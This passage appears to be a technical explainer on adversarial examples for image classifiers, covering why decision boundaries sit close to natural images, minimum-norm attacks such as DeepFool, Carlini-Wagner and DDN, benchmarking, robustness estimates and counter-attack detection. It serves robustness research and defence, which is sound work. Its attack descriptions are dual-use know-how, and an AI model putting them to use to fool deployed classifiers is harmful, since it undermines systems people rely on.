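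The proof compares the size of the output, the length of its gradient, and the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The output adds up $k$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about $\sqrt{k}$, so dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ gives $f(x)$ a size of about 1. The gradient has a length of about 1 for the same reason, so the boundary would be at a distance of about 1 if the slope stayed constant. When $\psi$ is smooth, the curvature is at most about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in any direction, so the gradient changes substantially only over a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 55 for an input of 3,072 entries. The boundary is much closer than that, so one step reaches it while the slope is still almost the same.

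A ReLU's slope jumps when the neuron switches on or off, so the proof can't limit its curvature and instead limits the number of neurons that switch. Over a move of fixed length, the chance that a given neuron switches is roughly $\sqrt{\log d / d}$ at most, so most of the gradient stays the same. The ReLU theorem requires somewhat more neurons than input entries, and both theorems exclude networks whose width is exponential in $d$.

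Bubeck and colleagues looked for the smallest multiplier $\eta$, up to $|\eta| = 20$, at which the single step $x + \eta\nabla f(x)$ changed the sign of the output. For each combination of input dimension and width, they tested 100 random networks with 100 random inputs each. With one hidden layer, every input changed sign once the dimension and the width were both above 50. The smallest multiplier stayed roughly constant as either increased. The same was true with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed a larger dimension and width before every input changed sign. The averages leave out inputs that never changed sign within the limit, so they understate the typical multiplier where there are many such inputs.

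The labels of an untrained network are meaningless, so short distances to another class can arise for reasons unrelated to the data. According to Bubeck and colleagues, the output of a ReLU network of this kind also changes sign after a step along $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$, which is the same direction for every input.

### Could any classifier do better?

The boundary may have to be close to natural images for every classifier, however well trained. Arguments for this rely on *concentration of measure*. A narrow band around the equator covers a small part of a globe's surface, but nearly all the surface of a sphere in thousands of dimensions. Other ways of dividing the sphere in half leave even fewer points far from the dividing line.

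Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this into a limit on robustness. Take a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of it. A random input from that class is either misclassified or within a distance $\varepsilon$ of another label with a probability of at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

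Here $V$ is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. For a class that fills half the sphere evenly, $V$ is 2, and with 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, all but about one input in 3.7 million is either misclassified or within distance $\varepsilon$ of a point that the classifier labels differently.

Pixel values between 0 and 1 form a cube, for which Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result. If a class fills half the cube evenly, at least 99.94% of its images are misclassified or within a Euclidean distance of 1 of another label, while the diagonal of the cube is 55. (The result is much weaker for the maximum norm, where only changes far below 1 are interesting.)

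The guarantee depends on how evenly the images fill the cube. Random pixels look like static, whereas neighbouring pixels in natural images resemble each other, so natural images occupy a minute part of the space. Even if each pixel were only restricted to half of its range, the peak density would be $2^{3072}$ times that of an even spread, and the guaranteed distance would rise from about 1 to about 18. That is two thirds of the length of a mid-grey image, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Shafahi and colleagues accept that their limits may not apply to highly concentrated data, and that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. The fact that most of a region's volume may lie near its edge doesn't explain why small changes alter the labels of natural images if those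 images all lie near the centre.

Fawzi and colleagues make an assumption about how images arise instead of one about density. They suppose that a function turns a list of random numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, into an image, and that moving the list by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$. A list of 100 such numbers typically lies about 10 from the origin, yet if a flat boundary splits the lists evenly, about two thirds of them lie within a distance of 1 from it. If no class contains more than half of the images, more than 80% of images are within $2L$ of another label, whatever the classifier. The result depends on how many numbers are in the list, not on the number of pixels.

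They then compared this limit with CIFAR-10 networks, using a generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. The distances below are fractions of a typical image's length, and each measured value is the 25th percentile across images.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any classifier | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Measured, with changes that stay among the generator's images | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
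| Measured, with any change | 0.0002 | 0.0020 |

The limit is 500 times the measured distance for the ordinary network and 50 times for the adversarially trained one. Fawzi and colleagues suspect the limit is too high because their estimate of smoothness is conservative. But adversarial training increased the distance tenfold on the same kind of data, so the data alone can't explain why the ordinary network's boundary is so close. Adversarial training also raised the error rate from 3.9% to 16.0%.

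For the ordinary network, the shortest change of any kind was also about 30 times shorter than the shortest change that stayed among the generator's images. This resembles the toy classifier's third pixel, whose huge weight affected no natural image. However, the generator may have missed fine detail in real photographs that could help with classification.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

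Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small changes to an image can change a classifier's prediction because the classifier relies on useful but non-robust features. A feature is any number computed from an image. It is useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and non-robust if a small change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as a pair of ears.

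A small case of their model shows the effect on distance. Suppose a shape measurement $s$ averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a faint texture $t$ averages +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.025. If the two are independent and normally distributed, either one alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time, and both together 99.8%. The best classifier using both has a logit margin of $8s + 160t$, which puts an average cat 0.10 from the boundary. The best classifier using shape alone has a margin of $8s$, which puts the same cat 1.0 from the boundary. Adding texture therefore raises accuracy but cuts the distance by nine tenths. The shortest path to "dog" changes the cat's texture to that of an average dog and leaves its shape almost unchanged.

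To test whether real adversarial changes contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image until an ordinary network classified it as a different, chosen class. They relabelled each image with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person, and trained a new network on these images. They then tested the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

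| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the new class is random, some of the accuracy could come from visible features that the alteration shifted slightly, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. The last row rules this out as the main cause. If every altered cat is labeled "dog", a network that learns from visible features will call real cats dogs and do badly on the test. The network did better than guessing, so it must have learned mostly from the tiny changes.

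Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial inputs work this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images.

### Telling the explanations apart

Copying pixels enlarges an image without adding new patterns. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits this way and proved that the best achievable Euclidean distance to another class grows in exact proportion to the image's side length. Yet ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, as they did on Simon-Gabriel's enlarged photographs. The growth of the gradient can explain this, while new features and the geometry of the data cannot. With adversarial training, the distances did grow in proportion to side length, so the weakness came from ordinary training.

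Pixel count can't be the whole explanation either. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 have 3,136 pixel values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and both collections have ten classes. Shafahi and colleagues found networks trained on CIFAR-10 far easier to fool than those trained on the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of photographs, which spread more widely through the cube of possible pixel values. Photographs may also contain more textures that are faint but predictive, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

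Removing such textures from the training images is a more direct test. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept, as far as possible, only the features an adversarially trained network used. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and also fairly resistant to attack. The number of pixels and the training method were unchanged, so if they alone explained the vulnerability, resistance should not have improved. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images, so the images probably did not merely encode the first network's weights.

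An experimenter can apply the relabelling test to the end points of a step-count search by giving each one the label it reached, training a new network on them, and testing that network on natural images. Accuracy well above chance would mean that the paths follow features of the data. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret if the search stopped as soon as the label changed, because an input just across the boundary may contain too little of the new class's features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues used images that the first network assigned strongly to the new class.

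## Choosing the search method and checking its result

The length of any change that alters the label is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. A search that wanders or stalls also takes many steps, even when the boundary is close. A weak search can therefore make a classifier's prediction look harder to change than it is.

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) tested three MNIST networks with three searches. One network had ordinary training, one came from Mądry and colleagues, and Rony's group trained the third on adversarial inputs made with their own method. The table gives the median Euclidean size of the input changes that altered the label.

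| Search | Ordinary network | Network of Mądry and colleagues | Network of Rony and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.29 | 5.29 | 4.18 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.41 | 2.11 | 2.61 |
| Decoupled Direction and Norm | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2.58 |
| Smallest of the three for each image | 1.39 | 1.83 | 2.55 |

The second network appeared to be the most robust when measured with DeepFool alone. The other searches ranked the third network first and found that the second network's median distance to another class was almost two thirds shorter than DeepFool had estimated.

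In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on images altered by the older, single-step fast gradient sign method. Measuring the network's robustness with that same method exaggerated the effect of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Turning PGD into a distance search

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed range, without favoring shorter changes over longer ones. An experimenter can use it to measure distance by repeating the search with different ranges. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) double the range after each failure and halve it after each success until they have both a failure and a success. They then repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest range that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

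In the earlier linear example, the input with a confidence of 0.99 lies 7.63/255 from the boundary in the maximum norm. Ranges of 1, 2 and 4 (in units of 1/255) fail and 8 succeeds. Of the midpoints tried next, 6, 7 and 7.5 fail, 7.75 succeeds, 7.625 just fails and 7.6875 succeeds. After these ten runs, the estimate is within 1% of the true distance. On a real network, a run can also fail because the search was poor, even when the range was wide enough, and the estimate will then be too high.

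A minimum-norm attack does this in a single run. It crosses the boundary, then tries to shorten the change while keeping the new label. (DeepFool is an exception, since it stops at the first crossing.)

### How four minimum-norm attacks work

DeepFool treats the classifier as linear at the current image. With two classes and a logit margin $m$, it computes the shortest step that would bring the margin to zero if the slope stayed constant:

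$$r_i = -\frac{m(x_i)}{\lVert\nabla m(x_i)\rVert^2}\,\nabla m(x_i)$$

DeepFool steps toward the estimated class boundary, recomputes the slope, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to every other class's boundary and steps toward the one that seems nearest. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2% to push the image across.

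They found that fewer than three iterations were usually enough. But the method is greedy, and they say it has no guarantee of reaching the smallest change. It can still do very well on ordinary networks. On an ImageNet network, Rony and colleagues found a median distance of 0.27 with DeepFool, compared with 0.32 for their own method and 0.40 for Carlini and Wagner's, although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. (Their own method also had to round pixels to values that an image file can store.)

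A high number of DeepFool iterations mainly indicates that the margin is curved. The number does not measure distance to the boundary. On the linear classifier, one iteration is enough for both the 0.99 input and the 0.999999 input, although the second is three times as far from the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combine the length of the change and the label into a single quantity to minimise:

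$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the squared length of the change $\delta$. The second shrinks as the logit of the target class $t$ rises relative to the others. Using logits avoids the flattening caused by softmax. With $\kappa = 0$, going beyond the boundary doesn't reduce the second term further, while a larger $\kappa$ produces adversarial inputs with a higher margin. Carlini and Wagner also write each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and adjust $w$ instead of the pixel. The pixel then always lies between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need clipping.

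Choosing the constant $c$ makes the method slow. For the 0.99 input of the linear classifier, any $c$ below about 1.2 leaves the best solution short of the boundary, and at $c = 0.6$ the search stops halfway there. The 0.999999 input needs a $c$ of at least 3.6. If $c$ is much too large, the second term dominates and the change tends to be longer than necessary. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best value ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ depending on the image, so the method has to try several values for each image. With the original settings of nine values and up to 10,000 iterations for each, their run on a thousand ImageNet images took more than 35 hours, compared with under 10 minutes for 100 iterations of their own method.

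That method, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), removes the need for $c$ by handling the direction and the length of the change separately. It begins with a radius of 1, then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to a set length, and add it to the change.
2. Reduce the radius by 5% if the current image already has a new label, or increase it by 5% if it doesn't.
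3. Rescale the whole change so that its length equals the new radius, and clip the pixels.

Once the search reaches the boundary, it crosses back and forth. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05, shrinking it by 0.25%, while the gradient steps turn the change toward a better direction. At the end, the search returns the shortest change that altered the label. The scaling in the first step also guards against saturation.

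The experimenter fixes the number of DDN iterations in advance, so it is the same for every image. The first iteration at which the label changes could be recorded instead, but it grows with the logarithm of the distance, so each doubling of the distance adds about 14 iterations. On the linear classifier, the label first changes at iteration 11 for the 0.99 input and 33 for the 0.999999 input, and it would change at iteration 1 for any input less than 1.05 from the other class. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, where DDN's median distance is about 0.13, the label would change at iteration 1 for nearly every image.

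The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, looks for the smallest change in the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm, or the sum of absolute changes. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary near the current image as flat. It then steps toward a point between two points on that flat boundary, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original, which keeps the search from drifting away from the original. Whenever the label changes, it moves part of the way back toward the original and continues. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that also reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it to shorten the change.

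The table shows how much computation each method takes and what each count means. The figures for DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner, and DDN are averages reported by Rony and colleagues for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. FAB's figures come from one Euclidean-distance test by Cinà and colleagues, with a cap of about 2,000 passes through the network.

| Search | Cost per image | What the number of iterations reflects |
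|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of equal length | One gradient per step | Distance, if the path is nearly straight |
| DeepFool | 25 gradients | Mostly curvature |
| Carlini and Wagner | 36,009 gradients | The solver's settings and stopping rule |
| DDN | 100 to 1,000 gradients | The experimenter's setting |
| FAB | 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes | The experimenter's setting |

An experimenter who wants a step count should therefore use a search with steps of equal size, and estimate the distance separately with a minimum-norm attack.

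### Which searches come closest to the boundary

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but they test different networks and allow different amounts of computing. AttackBench compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. Cinà and colleagues took the implementations from six software libraries and from the attack designers' own code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks with all 10,000 test images, and a selection on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images. Each attack kept its default settings and could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark recorded the best altered image from each run, because many programs return only the last one.

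To score an attack, they first take the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. They then plot the share of images that keep the correct label as the allowed change grows, and measure the area under that curve. If $A$ is the area for one attack, $A^*$ the area for the best distances combined, $\rho$ the accuracy on unaltered images, and $\varepsilon_0$ the point at which the best curve reaches zero, the *optimality* of the attack is

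$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Suppose three correctly labelled images have best distances of 1, 2 and 3, and one attack finds distances of 1, 3 and 6. $\varepsilon_0$ is 3, so the distance of 6 counts as 3. The areas are the averages of these distances, 2.33 for the attack and 2 for the best curve, which gives an optimality of 0.67. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the pool did better on any image, but the true boundary may still be closer than the attack found.

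On CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD tied for the highest average optimality for the Euclidean norm, at 92.9%. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its own step size, here combined with the search over ranges. A targeted version of APGD scored highest for the maximum norm (97.6%), PDPGD for the sum of absolute changes (93.2%), and σ-zero for the number of changed values (98.4%). DDN, σ-zero and targeted APGD also scored highest in their norms on ImageNet. Rony and Cinà, who co-wrote AttackBench, helped design DDN and σ-zero respectively, but anyone can check the result because the code is public.

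Nearly all the leading attacks discard the gradient's original length, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Fixed steps lower the score only slightly under the maximum norm, where the basic method, which repeats sign steps, still scored 94.6%. A single step scored only 62.9%.

The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, ordinary PGD under the Euclidean norm scored 94.9% in one library and 29.4% in another. On ImageNet, two versions of APGD scored 95.9% and 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two versions used different losses by default. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

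A search can have a high success rate and still perform very poorly. On one CIFAR-10 network with a defence that disturbs its gradients, a version of DeepFool changed the label of every image but had an optimality of 0.9% under the Euclidean norm. Two versions of FAB succeeded on over 90% of images with an optimality below 2%, while APGD reached an optimality of 95.8%. Methods that rely on a flat approximation of the boundary perform badly when the local slope is misleading. Since no attack reached an average optimality of 100%, Cinà and colleagues suggest combining several.

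Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, follow this up by building combinations of attacks. They start with no attacks and repeatedly spend more passes on whichever attack improves optimality most per pass. They chose the combinations using 17 adversarially robust networks, then compared them on 13 others with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that tests one range at a time. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks for the Euclidean norm, 10 for the maximum norm, and all 13 for the sum of absolute changes.

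Most of the differences were small. AutoAttack already scored above 98% on every test network for the maximum norm, and the largest gap for the Euclidean norm was 98.4% against 93.7%. Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten ranges, so differences of a few tenths of a percent mean little. Four members of the team also worked on AttackBench, so this isn't an independent check of that benchmark. Some attacks in the combinations needed only 100 or 200 passes, which suggests that a second method can be added without much more computation.

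### Estimating the distance from below

An upper limit cannot guarantee that an image is safe. As Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, a security guarantee needs a lower limit, a distance within which no change can alter the label. If nobody knows the steepest slope of the margin, one option is to estimate it by sampling. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) does this with a score called CLEVER:

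1. Choose random points within a distance $R$ of the image, and compute the length of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Divide the points into batches and keep only the greatest length from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve for maxima that have an upper end, and take that end $\hat a$ as the steepest slope.
4. Divide the image's margin by $\hat a$, and report $R$ if the result is larger than $R$.

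The linear classifier's gradient has length 2.77 at every point, so dividing the margin by the steepest slope gives the exact boundary distance, which is 1.66 for the 0.99 input. On a deep network, the score is a sound estimate only if the slope has a finite maximum within the sampled region, the batch maxima follow the assumed curve, and the random points fall close enough to the steepest places. The last condition is hard to check in thousands of dimensions, where even a large sample covers almost none of the region.

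CLEVER fails when a network's output is flat at most points and steep at a few. Suppose the linear classifier first rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels. The output then changes only when a pixel jumps to another level, and the gradient is zero everywhere else. Random points almost never land on a jump, so the estimated slope is zero and the score is $R$, however large $R$ is. But if the pixel values are evenly spread between levels, a coordinated change of about 8/255 moves enough pixels to the next level to change the label of the 0.99 input. A gradient search from this image would also fail, so the two methods would agree on a distance that is far too large.

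Goodfellow showed that CLEVER overestimates distances for this kind of reason, and concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) later extended the score to networks whose input first passes through a step without a usable gradient, but the extended score is still an estimate from samples.

A *certified lower limit* comes from a proof about every input within a stated distance. The inequality of Kalita and Singh in the first section gives one if its constant $L$ is a proven limit on how fast the logits can change. For the toy classifier, the inequality gave 0.27 and the search gave 0.30, so the true distance lies between them.

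For deep networks, the limits that are easy to prove are loose. One such limit comes from multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. If each of ten layers can at most double it, $L$ is 1,024, and a margin of 4.6 guarantees a distance of only 0.003. No input is likely to meet the worst case in all ten layers at once, so the true distance may be hundreds of times larger. Tighter proofs track the range of values that each neuron can take, but they require more computation. A loose certified limit from any of these proofs makes a classifier look weaker than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by a poor search.

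### Signs of a false high count

*Gradient masking* means that a network's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial inputs, although such inputs exist nearby. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree. Rony and colleagues recount that misleading gradients made many published defences look stronger than they later proved to be.

Searches can also fail because of bad settings or faulty code. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) sorts failures by their effect on the search and proposes six automatic indicators, each linked to a fix. The paper tests them on more than 15 models in three application areas. The following checks are a simpler version that anyone can run on a sample of images before trusting a set of step counts.

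1. Record the gradient's length at every step. If it is close to zero while confidence stays high, repeat the search with the logit margin as the loss. A sharp fall in the counts means that the first ones came from saturation.
2. Plot the loss for the censored runs. If it stopped rising well before the step limit, more steps won't help. Many pixels at the edge of the allowed range point to the range as the cause. Otherwise the search has probably stalled, as in the run of Wang and colleagues that reached 50 steps when a better search needed about 15.
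3. Halve the step length and double the step limit. On the linear classifier this raises the count of the 0.99 input from 8 to 16 but leaves its net displacement at 8/255. If the displacement changes by much more than one step, the path depends on the step size.
4. Repeat the search from several random starts. Widely different results for the same image mean that some runs are getting stuck, and the shortest change is the best available estimate.
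5. Remove the limit on the size of the change, keeping only the limits on pixel values. It is then always possible to turn one picture into a picture of another class, so an image that never changes label reveals a fault in the search. Cinà and colleagues use this check too.
6. Run a minimum-norm attack that uses a different loss and step rule, and increase its iterations until the distance stops falling. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) used this rule to choose 500 iterations for Carlini and Wagner's method.

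For DDN, increasing the iterations from 100 to 1,000 reduced the median distance on CIFAR-10 only from 0.133 to 0.132, so 100 were nearly enough. But the distance also barely changes with more iterations when a search is stuck, so the sixth check uses a different method. If the second search finds a much shorter change than the first, the original step count reflects the path the first search took and should not be used as a distance.

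### Censored runs and the median

Suppose ten images have the following step counts, with a limit of 50 steps:

3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, over 50, over 50, over 50

Three runs are censored. There are several ways to average these counts, and most of them give misleading results.

| Treatment of the censored runs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.6 | 5 |
| Record them as 50 | 18.9 | 7 |
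| Raise the limit to 200, with the same three still unfinished, and record them as 200 | 63.9 | 7 |

Leaving out the censored runs removes the images that were hardest to move, which makes the classifier look weaker. Recording those runs at the limit makes the mean depend on a number the experimenter chose. The median stays at 7 because it depends only on the fifth and sixth values when the counts are sorted, and any count above 50 belongs at the end of the list. This works as long as fewer than half of the runs are censored. If five of the ten were censored, the sixth value would be unknown, and we could give only a lower bound for the median.

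When Rony and colleagues ran DeepFool on the ordinary MNIST network, it failed on about a quarter of the images. The mean distance over the successful runs was 1.97. The median over all the images was higher, at 2.29, because it included the failures, each recorded as the distance to a uniform grey image.

The choice of step limit has little effect on the median, but a search that does badly on most images can still make it wrong. If a better search changed the labels of the three censored images in 6 steps each, the median would fall only from 7 to 6. The median would be as wrong as the individual counts, however, if the original search had taken a roundabout path on all ten images. The median also doesn't show how the hardest images behave, so the number of censored runs should appear beside it. Reporting the share of images that still have their original label after each number of steps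 would give more detail. Here that share is 60% after 5 steps and 30% from step 9 to the limit.

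## Adversarial inputs made with the smallest change need fewer steps than natural images

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that alters an image's label, so the resulting image lies just across the decision boundary. A second search that starts from this image and tries to change its new label therefore usually returns it to its original class within a step or two.

In the linear example, eight sign steps of 1/255 change the prediction for the natural input from A, with a confidence of 0.99, to B, with a confidence of only 0.56. One step in the opposite direction changes the prediction back to A, so the adversarial input has a count of 1, compared with 8 for the natural input.

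The result depends on when the attacker stops. Suppose the attacker moves every pixel by 0.05, regardless of where the boundary is. The confidence in B reaches 0.96, and crossing back over the boundary takes six steps. For a natural input with a confidence of 0.88, which starts closer to the boundary, the same change produces an adversarial input that needs more steps than the natural one, ten compared with four.

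A simple inequality covers all these cases. If $x$ is a natural input, $x'$ is an adversarial input made from it, and $d$ is the boundary distance, then for any classifier and any norm

$$d(x) + d(x') \le \lVert x' - x\rVert$$

The straight line from $x$ to $x'$ covers at least $d(x)$ before the label changes. The rest of the line connects $x'$ to an input with a different label, so it is at least $d(x')$ long. An adversarial input is therefore closer to a boundary than its original whenever the change between them is shorter than $2d(x)$. The smallest possible change has length $d(x)$, so $d(x') = 0$. A change longer than $2d(x)$ may leave the adversarial input farther from a boundary than the original.

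### Attacking the same image twice

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, use this effect to detect adversarial images. They attack an image of unknown origin and measure the length of the change that alters its label. A very short change suggests that somebody has already attacked the image. Rottmann and colleagues credit the idea to Worzyk and Kramer, who tried it on MNIST in 2018, and say that Zhou and colleagues later reinvented it. The 2020 paper adds a proof for Carlini and Wagner's attack in the Euclidean norm.

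The proof uses an untargeted version of the attack with $\kappa = 0$, so the label term of its loss is zero once the label has changed. The loss then depends only on the length of the change to the image, and gradient steps lead straight back toward the original, so the attack can't settle inside the new class. Rottmann and colleagues show that, with a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the attack converges to a *stationary point*, where no small step lowers the loss. If the attack succeeds, that point must lie on the boundary, though it isn't necessarily the boundary point nearest to the original image.

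The proof next bounds how far the second attack moves. Suppose the first attack stops within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its stationary point. If the second attack takes small enough steps and stops as soon as the label changes, it stays within $3\varepsilon$ of that point. Running the first attack longer shrinks $\varepsilon$, so the length of the second change approaches zero. Natural images are still some positive distance from the boundary, so in the limit a threshold on the length of the change separates them perfectly from the adversarial inputs.

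A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions where the logits are linear. The proof requires that the margin have a nonzero slope in every region, that no edge between regions run along the decision boundary, and that the first attack end so close to its stationary point that only regions touching that point matter. Rottmann and colleagues could check this last condition only on an artificial problem with two input values and a network of eight hidden neurons. On that problem, detection became perfect as the first attack ran longer. They saw a similar trend on CIFAR-10 but couldn't check the conditions there.

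They then ran both attacks for 1,000 iterations with default settings. The table gives a *separation score*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen natural image needs a larger change than a randomly chosen attacked image.

| Norm used by both attacks | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | 0.919 | 0.987 |
| Euclidean | 0.991 | 0.960 |
| Maximum | 0.963 | 0.956 |

The two attacks don't have to use the same norm. The highest score of all, 0.997, came from ImageNet images attacked under the maximum norm and then tested by the number of changed pixels. The CIFAR-10 figures for the Euclidean norm come from 5,000 natural and 5,000 attacked images. At one of the thresholds the researchers chose, the test wrongly flagged 208 natural images and missed 183 attacked ones. (The paper's text gives 16 and 56, but its reported accuracy of 96.1% fits the larger numbers.)

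The second attack also returned most images to their original class, 99.94% of them on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the share fell to 73.3% when the first attack aimed at a chosen wrong class. Such an image may have passed through the regions of other classes on its way to the target, so its nearest boundary isn't always the one with its original class.

These are measurements of distance, and step counts need a test of their own.

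### Estimated distances for four kinds of adversarial image

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared natural images with adversarial ones. They expected natural images to be harder to move to another class for two reasons. Training repeatedly lowers the loss on natural images, which tends to leave them some way from the boundary. Attackers usually want a change too small to notice, so their images end up just across it. This reasoning only requires natural images to be farther from a boundary than adversarial ones, so it is consistent with the earlier measurements, which showed that natural images are also close to a boundary on an ordinary network.

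To estimate distances, Zhao and colleagues used CLEVER, the score based on sampled gradients. They took the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 and altered them with four attacks:

- the single-step fast gradient sign method, with a change of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10;
- the basic iterative method, which repeats smaller sign steps within the same limits;
- a saliency-map attack, which repeatedly picks the pixel that most favours a target class and changes it as far as possible;
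- Carlini and Wagner's attack with $\kappa = 0$.

The MNIST network labelled 99.1% of test images correctly, and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network labelled 80.3% correctly. The table gives the untargeted scores with 90% confidence intervals.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.56 ± 0.33 | 0.385 ± 0.185 |
| Single step | 0.109 ± 0.051 | 0.274 ± 0.163 |
| Repeated steps | 0.026 ± 0.003 | 0.033 ± 0.003 |
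| Saliency map | 0.055 ± 0.006 | 0.013 ± 0.002 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.0004 ± 0.0001 | 0.0005 ± 0.0002 |

Carlini and Wagner's images scored about 8,900 times lower than natural ones on MNIST and 770 times lower on CIFAR-10. The single-step images on CIFAR-10 scored only 1.4 times lower, and the two intervals overlap too much to establish a difference with 100 images. This is the pattern to expect from the inequality. The size of a single step is fixed regardless of where the boundary is, so the step can end well past it.

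Zhao and colleagues also computed scores for particular target classes. When the target was the class with the second-highest probability, the results were almost the same as the untargeted ones. For an adversarial image, that class is often the original one, which fits the idea that the nearest boundary is the one the attacker has just crossed. When the target was the class with the fifth-highest probability, the ratio for Carlini and Wagner's images on MNIST fell from about 8,900 to 28.

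The order of the scores is more reliable than their size. If the score of 3.56 for natural MNIST images is a Euclidean distance, it is much too high. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the predicted labels of the same 100 images with alterations that averaged 1.71, and searches on Rony and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network found a median distance of about 1.4. *Attack as Detection* (2024), a follow-up by Zhao's group, repeated the measurement on a newly trained MNIST network with nearly the same accuracy. Natural images scored 0.0069, single-step images 0.0031, and Carlini and Wagner's images 0.0001. The natural score had fallen by a factor of about 500, and its ratio to the single-step score had fallen from 33 to 2. Natural images still scored highest and Carlini and Wagner's lowest, but the new scores don't support a claim that adversarial images are "thousands of times"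 closer to the boundary.

### Why Zhao and colleagues counted iterations

CLEVER was also very slow, taking about 450 seconds to compute an untargeted score for one MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on the graphics card Zhao and colleagues used. They therefore replaced it with the amount of computation a successful attack takes, assuming that an image near the boundary takes little computation to attack.

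At first they used the attack's running time to measure how hard a prediction was to change. They ran the saliency-map attack on 100 images from each collection with CLEVER scores between 0 and 0.3, and the time rose with the score. But running time also depends on the computer and on what else it is running. The number of iterations rose along with the time and doesn't depend on these things, so they used it for the rest of the work.

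They tried eight attacks as probes, meaning searches that someone runs on an image to test it. They rejected four:

- The single-step method has only one step, so natural and adversarial images cost the same.
- Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps searching for a shorter change after it succeeds and may stop early when progress stalls, so its cost didn't differ consistently between the two groups.
- A local search often failed, which produced many extreme running times.
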